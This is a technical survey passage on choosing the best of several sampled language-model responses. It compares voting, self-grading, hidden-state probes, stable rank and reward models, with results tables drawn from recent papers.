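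A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair of candidates, but it is less reliable. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a knockout among eight candidates scored 70%, and comparing every pair scored 75.67%. Coverage was 80%, so comparing every pair closed more than half of the gap between the knockout's score and the highest possible score. When one candidate was right and the other wrong, the judges' majority vote picked the right one 87.9% of the time. If that rate held in every match, a lone right candidate would win all three of the matches it needs only about 68% of the time.

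Larger groups can work better still. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, put responses into random groups of four, have the model score the responses in each group together, and repeat with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, with 128 responses from two small models, this method scored 2 to 7 points higher than the better of separate grading and the V1 tournament. On code, all three methods reached similar accuracy.

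One of their examples shows why comparison helps. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. Of 128 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, based on the false assumption that each number was greater than 1. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model grade one of the wrong responses on its own 20 times, and 19 times it gave a score of 10 out of 10. When it graded the same response 20 times in random groups of four, it gave a score of 1 or 2 17 times. In one group that included a right response, the model identified the false assumption as the reason the answers differed.

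Comparing responses can't expose an error that all of them make. In this example, about 14% of random groups containing the wrong response would have only responses that answer 576.

### What repeated grading cannot fix

Grading each response many times and averaging the scores removes random variation, but not a consistent preference for a wrong response. For a pair with one right and one wrong response, let $p$ be the probability that the wrong one gets at least as high a final score. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

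$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The probability $p$ that the model ranks a wrong response above a right one is the sum of a squared bias, $p^2$, and a variance, $p(1-p)$. If the right response has the higher expected score, more grading moves $p$ towards 0, and both terms shrink with it. If the wrong response has the higher expected score, more grading moves $p$ towards 1, so the variance still shrinks but the model ranks the pair wrongly almost every time.

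After 20 rounds of grading in groups of four, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. The accuracy of the selected responses was still 14.3 points below coverage on average. They found the same pattern in a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on command-line tasks. With eight attempts per task, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage.

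Repeated grading therefore has the same limit as voting.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for self-evaluation is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished one only means looking for repeated digits. Trivia answers aren't easier to check in this way, because a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably rely on the same belief when it checks its answer.

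Results by type of task partly support this. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results for each type, with 200 responses per question. In the truth-teller puzzles, the model must work out who is lying, and in the zebra puzzles it must use a list of clues to match people to their attributes.

| Task | Vote | Self-checking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 75.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
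| Zebra puzzles | 50.0% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| Spatial puzzles | 33.3% | 46.7% | 95.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 25.0% | 22.7% | 45.5% |

Self-checking beat voting on every task except the olympiad questions. Zhao and colleagues say the unusual format of those questions didn't suit their method. But none of these tasks mainly tests factual knowledge.

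In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range, with 37 models and nine benchmarks, including some on facts and common sense. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept sampling until the checker accepted a response. With unlimited sampling, this gain is the share of accepted responses that are right minus the share of all responses that are right.

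Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and, when grading its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it accepts 90% of the wrong ones too, there is no gain, even though it still accepts most of its right answers.

Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most from checking. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and those gains were small on every benchmark. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They gained more from checking answers by models from other families.

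This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Errors left in a finished response have often already been missed in one check by the same model.

Another explanation is that strong models make errors that are hard for any checker to see. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked individual steps in solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been less obvious, and Gemini's poor result on its own work may not reflect a bias towards it.

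*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations using questions about medical images. It compares how often six models accepted their own wrong answers with how often they accepted other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

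Self-checking works best on tasks where the model can test an answer against the question, such as logic puzzles, and worst where checking requires the same knowledge the model lacked when it answered. Singhi and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Llama-3.3-70B needed four times as much compute to beat voting on science questions as it did on mathematics.

Training can also make a model better at checking answers, but this kind of training needs labels that mark answers as right or wrong. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising this, and also became better at judging another model's solutions. Singh and colleagues trained a model to solve programming problems and, at the same time, to compare its own solutions, using tests to decide which were correct.

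### Preference for familiar text

A judge may favour its own writing even when it is no better than the alternatives. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models scored their own text above text that human readers judged equally good. All three models tested could also recognise their own text more often than chance. When the researchers changed this ability through further training, the preference rose and fell with it.

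Later work has questioned how much of this is self-preference. A strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better. On hard questions, a judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

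Such controls changed the results for newer models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Before any adjustment, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own text significantly higher than other models' text, Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower, and the other five showed no significant difference. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the texts.

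A model's preference for its own work doesn't change how it ranks its own responses if every response gets the same bonus. But if the model accepts or rejects each response separately, the bonus makes it accept more wrong ones. If scores are capped at 10, the bonus can also push good and bad responses to the same top score.

A preference for familiar text is more of a problem, because some of a model's responses are more typical of it than others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity. Suppose a right but unusual solution deserves a 7 and a wrong but typical one deserves a 6. If the model adds 2 points for familiarity, it will choose the wrong one. Self-grading would then favour the errors the model makes most often, much as voting does.

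Little direct evidence shows how large this effect is. In the closest test, Buvanesh and colleagues had other models grade programming solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B. Gemma 4-E4B, another small model, made about as many consistent errors as Qwen did when grading its own work. When the two models compared pairs of right and wrong solutions, only Gemma chose correctly in 7.7% of pairs, and only Qwen did in 6.2%. Judging its own solutions therefore put Qwen at little or no disadvantage.

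Replacing Qwen with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, helped much more. It raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 57.0% to 71.6% on the programming problems and from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT. In that experiment, the judge's ability mattered more than whether it had written the solutions. But a stronger second model is an external grader, which self-evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary.

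## Reading correctness from the model's hidden states

A grading prompt captures only what the model expresses in its output. The model's hidden states may contain more information about whether a response is correct, and a probe reads them directly.

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits, which determine the next-token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Certainty scores depend only on the last layer's output, while a probe can use the hidden state of any layer.

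### How to build a probe

1. Sample responses to questions with known answers, and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the hidden state there for every response.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the marks from the hidden states.
4. Try other layers and positions, and keep the combination that works best on questions left out of the fitting.
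5. For a new question, score every sample with the probe and return the highest scorer.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant, it estimates

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The fitted $w$ and $b$ minimize the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that a response is right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

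For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this probe has 4,097 parameters, while a typical reward model has billions. Running the probe also takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states, whereas a reward model has to process the whole response again. The main practical restriction is that users need access to the hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide.

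### Which token to read

Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained linear probes on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), they report that the signal of correctness is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the sentence. They used a language model to locate the answer in each response.

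The table gives the AUROC of several scores for two of the models. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Score | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math problems | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
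| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

These figures overstate how well a probe can choose among samples. Each question had only one response, from greedy decoding, so the AUROC compares responses to different questions. The model computes the hidden state at the end of the question before it writes anything, so that state is identical for every sample. A probe on that state gives every sample of a question the same score, yet its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.82, presumably because it detects questions that the model tends to get right. This probably also explains some of the higher AUROC at the answer token.

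### Choosing among samples

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 responses per question, sampled at a temperature of 1. For Mistral 7B, this improved accuracy on all three datasets in the table. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose little on questions the model usually got right, but it rose by as much as 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong or its responses were split between two answers or spread over many.

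The largest gains are less impressive than they sound because they come from questions where one wrong answer takes at least half the samples. A majority vote is almost bound to fail on these questions, so any selector that sometimes disagrees with the majority will beat it. A user also can't tell in advance which questions belong to this group. The researchers tried to predict this from the hidden state of a single response. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with scattered answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept repeating a wrong answer, which are the errors voting can't correct.

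A more direct test of choosing within a question comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they paired every right answer $a$ with every wrong answer $\tilde a$ and measured how often a score $S$ put the right one first:

$$K = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{(a, \tilde a)} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(\tilde a)]$$

This is close to a within-question AUROC, except that each distinct answer counts once and a tie counts as a failure. They asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the candidates were 1,000 sampled answers, the greedy answer, and the known right answer if the model had not produced it.

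They trained the probe on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, so it could not succeed just by recognizing easy questions. The probe had a higher average $K$ than P(True) or token probabilities for every model and type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best of those scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B.

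One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced the fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and the highest-scoring wrong answer at 0.065. It ranked both correct answers above every wrong one, although a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

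On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that is encoded in the model but missing from its outputs. A selector can't choose the right answer to these questions because it is not among the samples. The next table shows the probe's results as a selector, averaged over the three models.

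| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the right answer always added | 32.0% |
| Always choosing a right sample | 44.3% |

The probe had a large lead in ranking pairs of answers, but selecting answers with it beat a vote by only 1.7 points. To be selected, the right answer has to outrank every wrong one, so a probe can rank most pairs correctly and still often select a wrong answer. If the right answer outranked each of 20 wrong answers with a probability of 90%, independently, it would come first only 12% of the time. The selection test also left out P(True), the strongest alternative to the probe for ranking pairs.

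### Probes on reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach several tentative answers before they finish. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long chains of reasoning into separate attempts at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to mark each attempt's answer as right or wrong. They then trained a small network to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the attempt, and often found that a linear probe was enough.

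A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME. A probe on a 32-billion-parameter model scored over 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 attempts at 25 problems. A probe on a non-reasoning Llama model did much worse on MATH than the 8-billion-parameter model's probe, even when both judged only final answers.

Before the model had written its answer, the probe could partly predict whether the attempt would succeed. Its predictions may reflect the difficulty of the question, as early certainty scores did in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

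Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop reasoning early instead of choosing among samples. On MATH, stopping once the estimated chance that the answer was right passed 85% saved about 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full chains. A cutoff of 90% saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. The rule was also about five points more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of attempts, with similar token use. But a probe that only recognized easy questions could also save tokens by stopping early on them, so this result doesn't show that probes can pick the best of several samples.

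### Scorers designed for best-of-N

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid having to choose a layer or token. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ and computes two numbers from them with linear formulas, a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score for a response is the weighted average

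$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

so the scorer can learn which tokens matter. They trained it on eight responses to each of 6,000 questions per dataset. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems with 64 samples each, for three models and several selectors. Skywork and Eurus are open reward models.

| Selector | Parameters | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
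| One sample | – | 39.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Eurus | 7.1 billion | 46.8% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| Eurus, further trained | 7.1 billion | 46.6% | 50.2% | 57.2% |
| Skywork | 7.5 billion | 48.8% | 53.4% | 61.6% |
| SWIFT | 0.2 to 0.3 million | 53.6% | 62.6% | 62.8% |

SWIFT did best with all three models, though it beat Skywork by only about a point with Ministral. Eurus has about 26,000 times as many parameters as the version of SWIFT for Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons cover reward models but not voting. Kang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at a lower temperature, and a plain vote among 64 responses scored 63.4% on MATH, about the same as SWIFT here.

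*HSRM* (2026) reads only the last layer's hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps, which it locates by paragraph breaks and similar punctuation. Like SWIFT, it reuses values computed during the original generation.

A selector can even do without fitted weights. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, subtract the hidden states at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, layer by layer, to get a summary $\Delta h$ of each response. They average the summaries of 10,000 correct responses to get a reference point $V$. A new response scores better the closer it is to that point:

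$$d = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta h_l - V_l \rVert$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. The method can also label a single response right or wrong by using a matching average of 10,000 wrong responses. It needs 20,000 labelled responses, although it involves no training in the usual sense.

With 64 samples per question, they compared a plain vote, the single closest response, and a vote among the closest 16. Each cell gives the three accuracies in that order.

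| Benchmark | Nemotron 1.5B | Polaris 4B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 66.7 / 70.0 | 80.0 / 83.3 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 90.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 / 40.0 / 43.3 | 80.0 / 76.7 / 83.3 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 |
| GPQA | 44.4 / 46.5 / 44.4 | 56.6 / 52.5 / 59.6 | 61.1 / 56.6 / 62.6 |

The filtered vote matched or beat the plain vote in all nine cases, while choosing the single closest response did worse than the plain vote in three. Certainty scores were likewise more reliable for improving a vote than for replacing it. For Polaris and DeepSeek, every AIME result was within one problem of the plain vote.

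### Using a probe on a new task

A probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. Orgad and colleagues tested every pairing of their ten datasets and found an AUROC above 0.5 in most cases. But the transferred probes rarely beat a simple score based on logits, so they may mostly have picked up information already in the output. Transfer was better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

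Zhang and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging. The table gives the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on MATH scored poorly on logic puzzles, but only 0.04 below a probe trained on the puzzles themselves. Transfer hurt calibration more. On AIME, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy rose from 0.10 to between 0.25 and 0.31. A gap that large would make a fixed cutoff for stopping early unreliable, but it matters less for selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

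Liang and colleagues built their reference points from mathematics problems, which may be why choosing the closest response did worse than voting on GPQA's science questions for two of the three models. They then built new reference points from questions on physics, law, finance and the humanities. With these, they labelled 60.4% of Nemotron's responses correctly, compared with 54.0% when GPT-4o was the judge. But 2,737 of the 4,000 responses had the same correct label, so always giving that label would have scored 68.4%.

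### Is a probe just a small reward model?

A probe trained to predict correctness from hidden states resembles a reward model in that it learns to score responses from labelled examples and can fail when the task changes. It is arguably different because it uses the generator's own hidden states, whereas a separate reward model uses only the text.

The prompt, the text so far and the model's weights determine the hidden states. If the same model reads a finished response after the same prompt, it computes the same states, apart from rounding. The states therefore contain no record of how the model wrote the response beyond what is in the text. They do reflect how this particular model processes the text, including any relevant facts it has learned that another model hasn't.

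The strongest evidence that the hidden states matter comes from a further-trained version of Eurus. Guo and colleagues trained it on the same questions and solutions as SWIFT, but it still scored 12.4 points lower than SWIFT on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K the gap was small, with Eurus averaging 88.4% and SWIFT 89.0%. The two methods also differ in other ways. Eurus kept its original training objective, and it had billions of weights to adjust on a small dataset, while SWIFT had only a few hundred thousand.

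Liang and colleagues' results, by contrast, give no sign that the hidden states must come from the model that generated the responses. They gave one model's responses to a second model and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. On AIME 2024, using Nemotron's states to choose among a DeepSeek model's responses raised accuracy from 76.7% with a plain vote to 80.0%. Using Polaris's states to choose among Qwen3-4B's responses gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 80.0% using Qwen's own. Each difference is a single problem, so these results don't prove that using a second model is better.

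Liang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of Nemotron and Polaris indicate correctness better because reinforcement learning rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models learned mostly by imitating correct solutions. But Zhang and colleagues' probes worked well on DeepSeek models trained by imitation. Such models may hold the same information in a form that a comparison with two averages is too crude to detect.

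Gekhman and colleagues found that answers can be ranked more accurately from a model's hidden states than from its outputs. They did not test another model's hidden states on the same answers, so it is unclear how much using the generator's own states helps. A fair test would be to train identical probes on the generator and on an equally capable second model, using the same responses and labels, and compare how well the probes rank answers to the same question.

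### Stable rank, a score without labels

Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, propose a score that needs no labelled responses at all. They put the last layer's hidden states for a response into a table $H$, with one row per token, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. The stable rank is

$$\text{SR}(H) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

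If one direction dominates, the stable rank is close to 1. Singular values of 6, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 41/36, or about 1.1, while three equal values give 3. Tang and Yang argue that good responses spread over more directions, because poor text tends to be repetitive or incoherent. The selector returns the response with the highest stable rank.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of better and worse responses, stable rank picked the better one 84.0% of the time with Qwen3-8B. Asking the same model to grade each response gave 83.7%. With four other models, stable rank scored 67% to 76%. Responses with a higher stable rank also tended to be shorter (a correlation of −0.29 with the number of tokens), so the score doesn't favor longer responses the way many reward models do.

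The explanation that good responses use more directions is less well supported than these results. If the number of directions were all that mattered, effective rank, another standard measure of how many directions the data occupy, should also identify the better response, but it did so only 54.5% of the time, close to guessing.

Tang and Yang tested best-of-N selection by stable rank with four small models on science and mathematics questions. They report an average gain of 11.3 percentage points over greedy decoding in the abstract, but their detailed results with 16 samples show gains of about 3 to 6 points per model. Stable rank also beat a random choice among the samples by 3 to 7 points. They did not compare it with voting.

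Marina and colleagues compared stable rank with voting, using up to 99 samples from Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions and on MATH-500. Stable rank was clearly less accurate, and sometimes its accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. They give two reasons. Stable rank is only weakly related to correctness, since the hidden states of an elaborate wrong response can spread over many directions and those of a short correct one over few. It also scores each response separately, so errors can't cancel as they do in a vote, and a larger set is more likely to contain a response with an unusually high score.

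The lack of cancelling explains why stable rank loses to voting, but not why its accuracy falls as samples increase. If the score were unrelated to correctness, its choice would be as good as a random sample, however many there were. Accuracy falls only if the responses with the most extreme scores are wrong more often than those it would pick from a smaller set. SWIFT also scores responses separately, and between 16 and 64 samples on MATH its accuracy rose for two models and fell by one point for the third. Separate scoring therefore doesn't have to fail as samples increase, and the weak link between stable rank and correctness is probably a more important reason for the fall in accuracy.

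## Comparison with reward models on questions with checkable answers

A fair comparison lets every selector choose from the same samples, because a luckier set can raise a selector's score by several points. In tests that meet this condition, neither voting nor a reward model is always better. Weighting the votes by reward is safer, since it rarely does worse than the better of the two.

### Results on the same samples

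*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* has the fullest comparison, with 32 samples per question from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The self-assessment score is the median token entropy near the end of a response, where the answer usually is, and the method selects the response with the lowest score. If the 32 responses average $L$ tokens in length and $H$ in entropy, the score covers roughly the last $\sqrt{L}/H$ tokens, or 400 tokens for $L$ = 10,000 and $H$ = 0.25. The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained to judge mathematics.

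Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, drew 24 samples from Qwen2.5-3B and scored them with ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, drew eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and scored them with six reward models of their own. The table gives accuracy in percent.

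| Model | Task | N | One sample | Vote | Self-assessment | Reward model, best-of-N | Reward-weighted vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 32 | 45.3 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 32 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 52.5 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 32 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA Diamond | 32 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 79.3 |
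| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 32 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 24 | 81.1 | 89.8 | – | 91.2 | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 24 | 63.6 | 74.8 | – | 71.0 | 74.2 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU (exam questions) | 24 | 65.8 | 70.4 | – | 74.6 | 74.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CRUXEval | 24 | 44.0 | 54.4 | – | 48.6 | 54.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven sets, mostly mathematics | 8 | – | 66.2 | – | 64.3–65.9 | – | 74.7 |

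Voting beat best-of-N with the reward model on five of the nine tasks and lost on four, excluding the last row, which is an average. The reward-weighted vote was at least as accurate as best-of-N on all nine tasks and was never more than 0.6 points below the plain vote.

The self-assessment score did about as well as the reward model on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. It was 2.5 points behind on HMMT, 6.7 behind on AIME 2026 and 7.2 ahead on programming. The competitions have only about 30 problems each, with standard errors of up to 3 points, so only the differences on AIME 2026 and programming mean much. Voting and self-assessment are also harder to tell apart when there are few samples. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) compared the two methods on the same sets of two to eight responses from Qwen3-4B, and voting averaged 33.9% against 33.8% for self-certainty.

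The HMMT row probably understates how well voting works, because the vote compared answers as raw text without converting them to a common form. Voting added about 15 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and equal answers nearly always match. It added half a point on HMMT, where answers can be fractions or expressions with roots, which a model may write in several ways. Counting equivalent expressions as the same answer might have closed some of the gap to the reward model.

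GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so lucky guesses may account for much of the gap between the best selector (47.9%) and coverage (79.3%).

### When the right answer is not the most common one

A reward model is more accurate than a vote among the sampled responses only if it picks correct answers that lost the vote on more questions than it rejects correct answers that won.

Some correct responses are very hard to find. One AIME 2024 problem asks how many ways there are to place black and white chips on a five-by-five grid under certain rules. Of 32 responses from Qwen3-4B, one gave the right answer, 902, and eleven answered 2. Voting and the reward model both failed to pick the right response. Self-assessment also failed, because ten wrong responses had lower entropy near the end than the right one.

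On most questions the choice of selector hardly matters. Singh and Chowdhury developed a rule that keeps sampling until there is strong statistical evidence that one answer has more than half of the model's probability. With a limit of 512 samples, the rule found such an answer on 65.2% of MATH-500 questions, and that answer was right 94.5% of the time. Accuracy over the whole set was 78.0%, which implies about 47% on the remaining third. A better selector could improve accuracy mainly on those questions.

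About 18 of the 326 answers with a certified majority were wrong. Singh and Chowdhury say that their rule certifies an answer just as fast when the model is confidently wrong as when it is right.

### How well the reward model fits the task

Reward models vary widely in quality. Singh and Chowdhury used four of them to score the same 24 samples per MATH-500 question. A single sample was right 63.6% of the time, and a plain vote was right 74.8% of the time.

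| Reward model | Best-of-N | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| Skywork V1 | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| ArmoRM | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.8% | 78.8% |

The results of best-of-N depended on the reward model. With Skywork V2, the newest of the four, it scored 13 points higher than a single sample, but with FsfairX it scored one point lower. The vote gained 11 points without requiring a choice of reward model, and only Skywork V2 beat it.

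A reward model's performance depends on its fit to the subject as well as its general quality. The mathematics reward model in the Qwen3-4B experiment did better than voting on science questions, but on programming it scored 14.8%, below the 18.9% for a randomly chosen response. It seems to have given higher scores to some feature of the incorrect programs. The process reward model that Kang and colleagues tested also did worse than voting on a programming task.

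Voting can outperform even reward models built for mathematics on math problems. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained six trial process reward models and scored each response by multiplying its step scores. None beat voting on average over seven benchmarks, although the best came within 0.3 points.

The six reward models differed mainly in where their labels came from. For one group, a model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step's label was whether, or how often, the completions reached the right answer. These labels cost little to produce but are noisy, since a model can reach the right answer after a bad step or a wrong answer after a good one. Another reward model learned from about 264,000 human-labelled examples.

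The model trained on human labels was the best at finding the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 56.5 on a benchmark for that skill against 40.1 for the best model trained on completions. Yet it did worse at best-of-N, with 64.9% against 65.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N gives full credit to a response with bad reasoning and a right final answer, so a reward model gains nothing by correctly giving such a response a lower score. The one-point difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat best-of-N accuracy as a measure of how well a reward model judges reasoning.

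These were preliminary models, so their defeat is weak evidence about reward models in general. Zhang and colleagues later released stronger ones, trained on examples where two labelling methods agreed on where the error was. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is the reward model in the Qwen3-4B rows of the first table, where it lost to voting by 9.1 points on AIME 2025 and 6.6 on AIME 2026. But responses averaged around 6,000 tokens, and that experiment gave the model only the last 2,048 tokens of each and treated them as a single step. The model was not designed for this, and it might have done better scoring each response step by step.

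### Weighting the votes by reward

Best-of-N lets one overrated response win outright, while a vote ignores everything the reward model knows. A reward-weighted vote adds up the rewards behind each answer instead. Singh and Chowdhury define the score of answer $a$ as

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \frac{e^{\bar r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\bar r_j/\tau}}, \qquad \bar r_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

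where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the result, since it cancels, but dividing by $\sigma$ puts different reward models on the same scale. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the rewards count. When $\tau$ is very high, every response has the same weight and the rule becomes a plain vote. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the top response takes all the weight and the rule becomes best-of-N.

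The invented example below has six samples. With fewer, voting, weighted voting and best-of-N can't return three different answers unless the vote is tied.

| Answer | Standardized rewards | Vote | Weighted vote, $\tau = 2$ | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.2, −0.9, −0.6 | **50%** | 28% | 0% |
| 24 | 0.4, 0.6 | 33% | **38%** | 0% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 17% | 34% | **100%** |

At $\tau = 2$, the response that answers 30 has a weight of $e^{0.85} = 2.34$. The two that answer 24 have weights of $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^{0.3} = 1.35$, which add up to 2.57. The weights of the three that answer 18 add up to 1.93, so 24 wins. It wins for any $\tau$ between about 1.7 and 3.4, while 30 wins at lower values and 18 at higher ones.

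The numbers alone don't determine which of the three is correct. A low $\tau$ is better if the reward model is good, and a high $\tau$ is better if it is poor. Choosing $\tau$ well therefore requires some questions with known answers, as does choosing the exponent in Borda voting.

After selecting an answer, the method returns the highest-reward response that gives that answer, so unlike a plain vote, it also chooses which solution to show.

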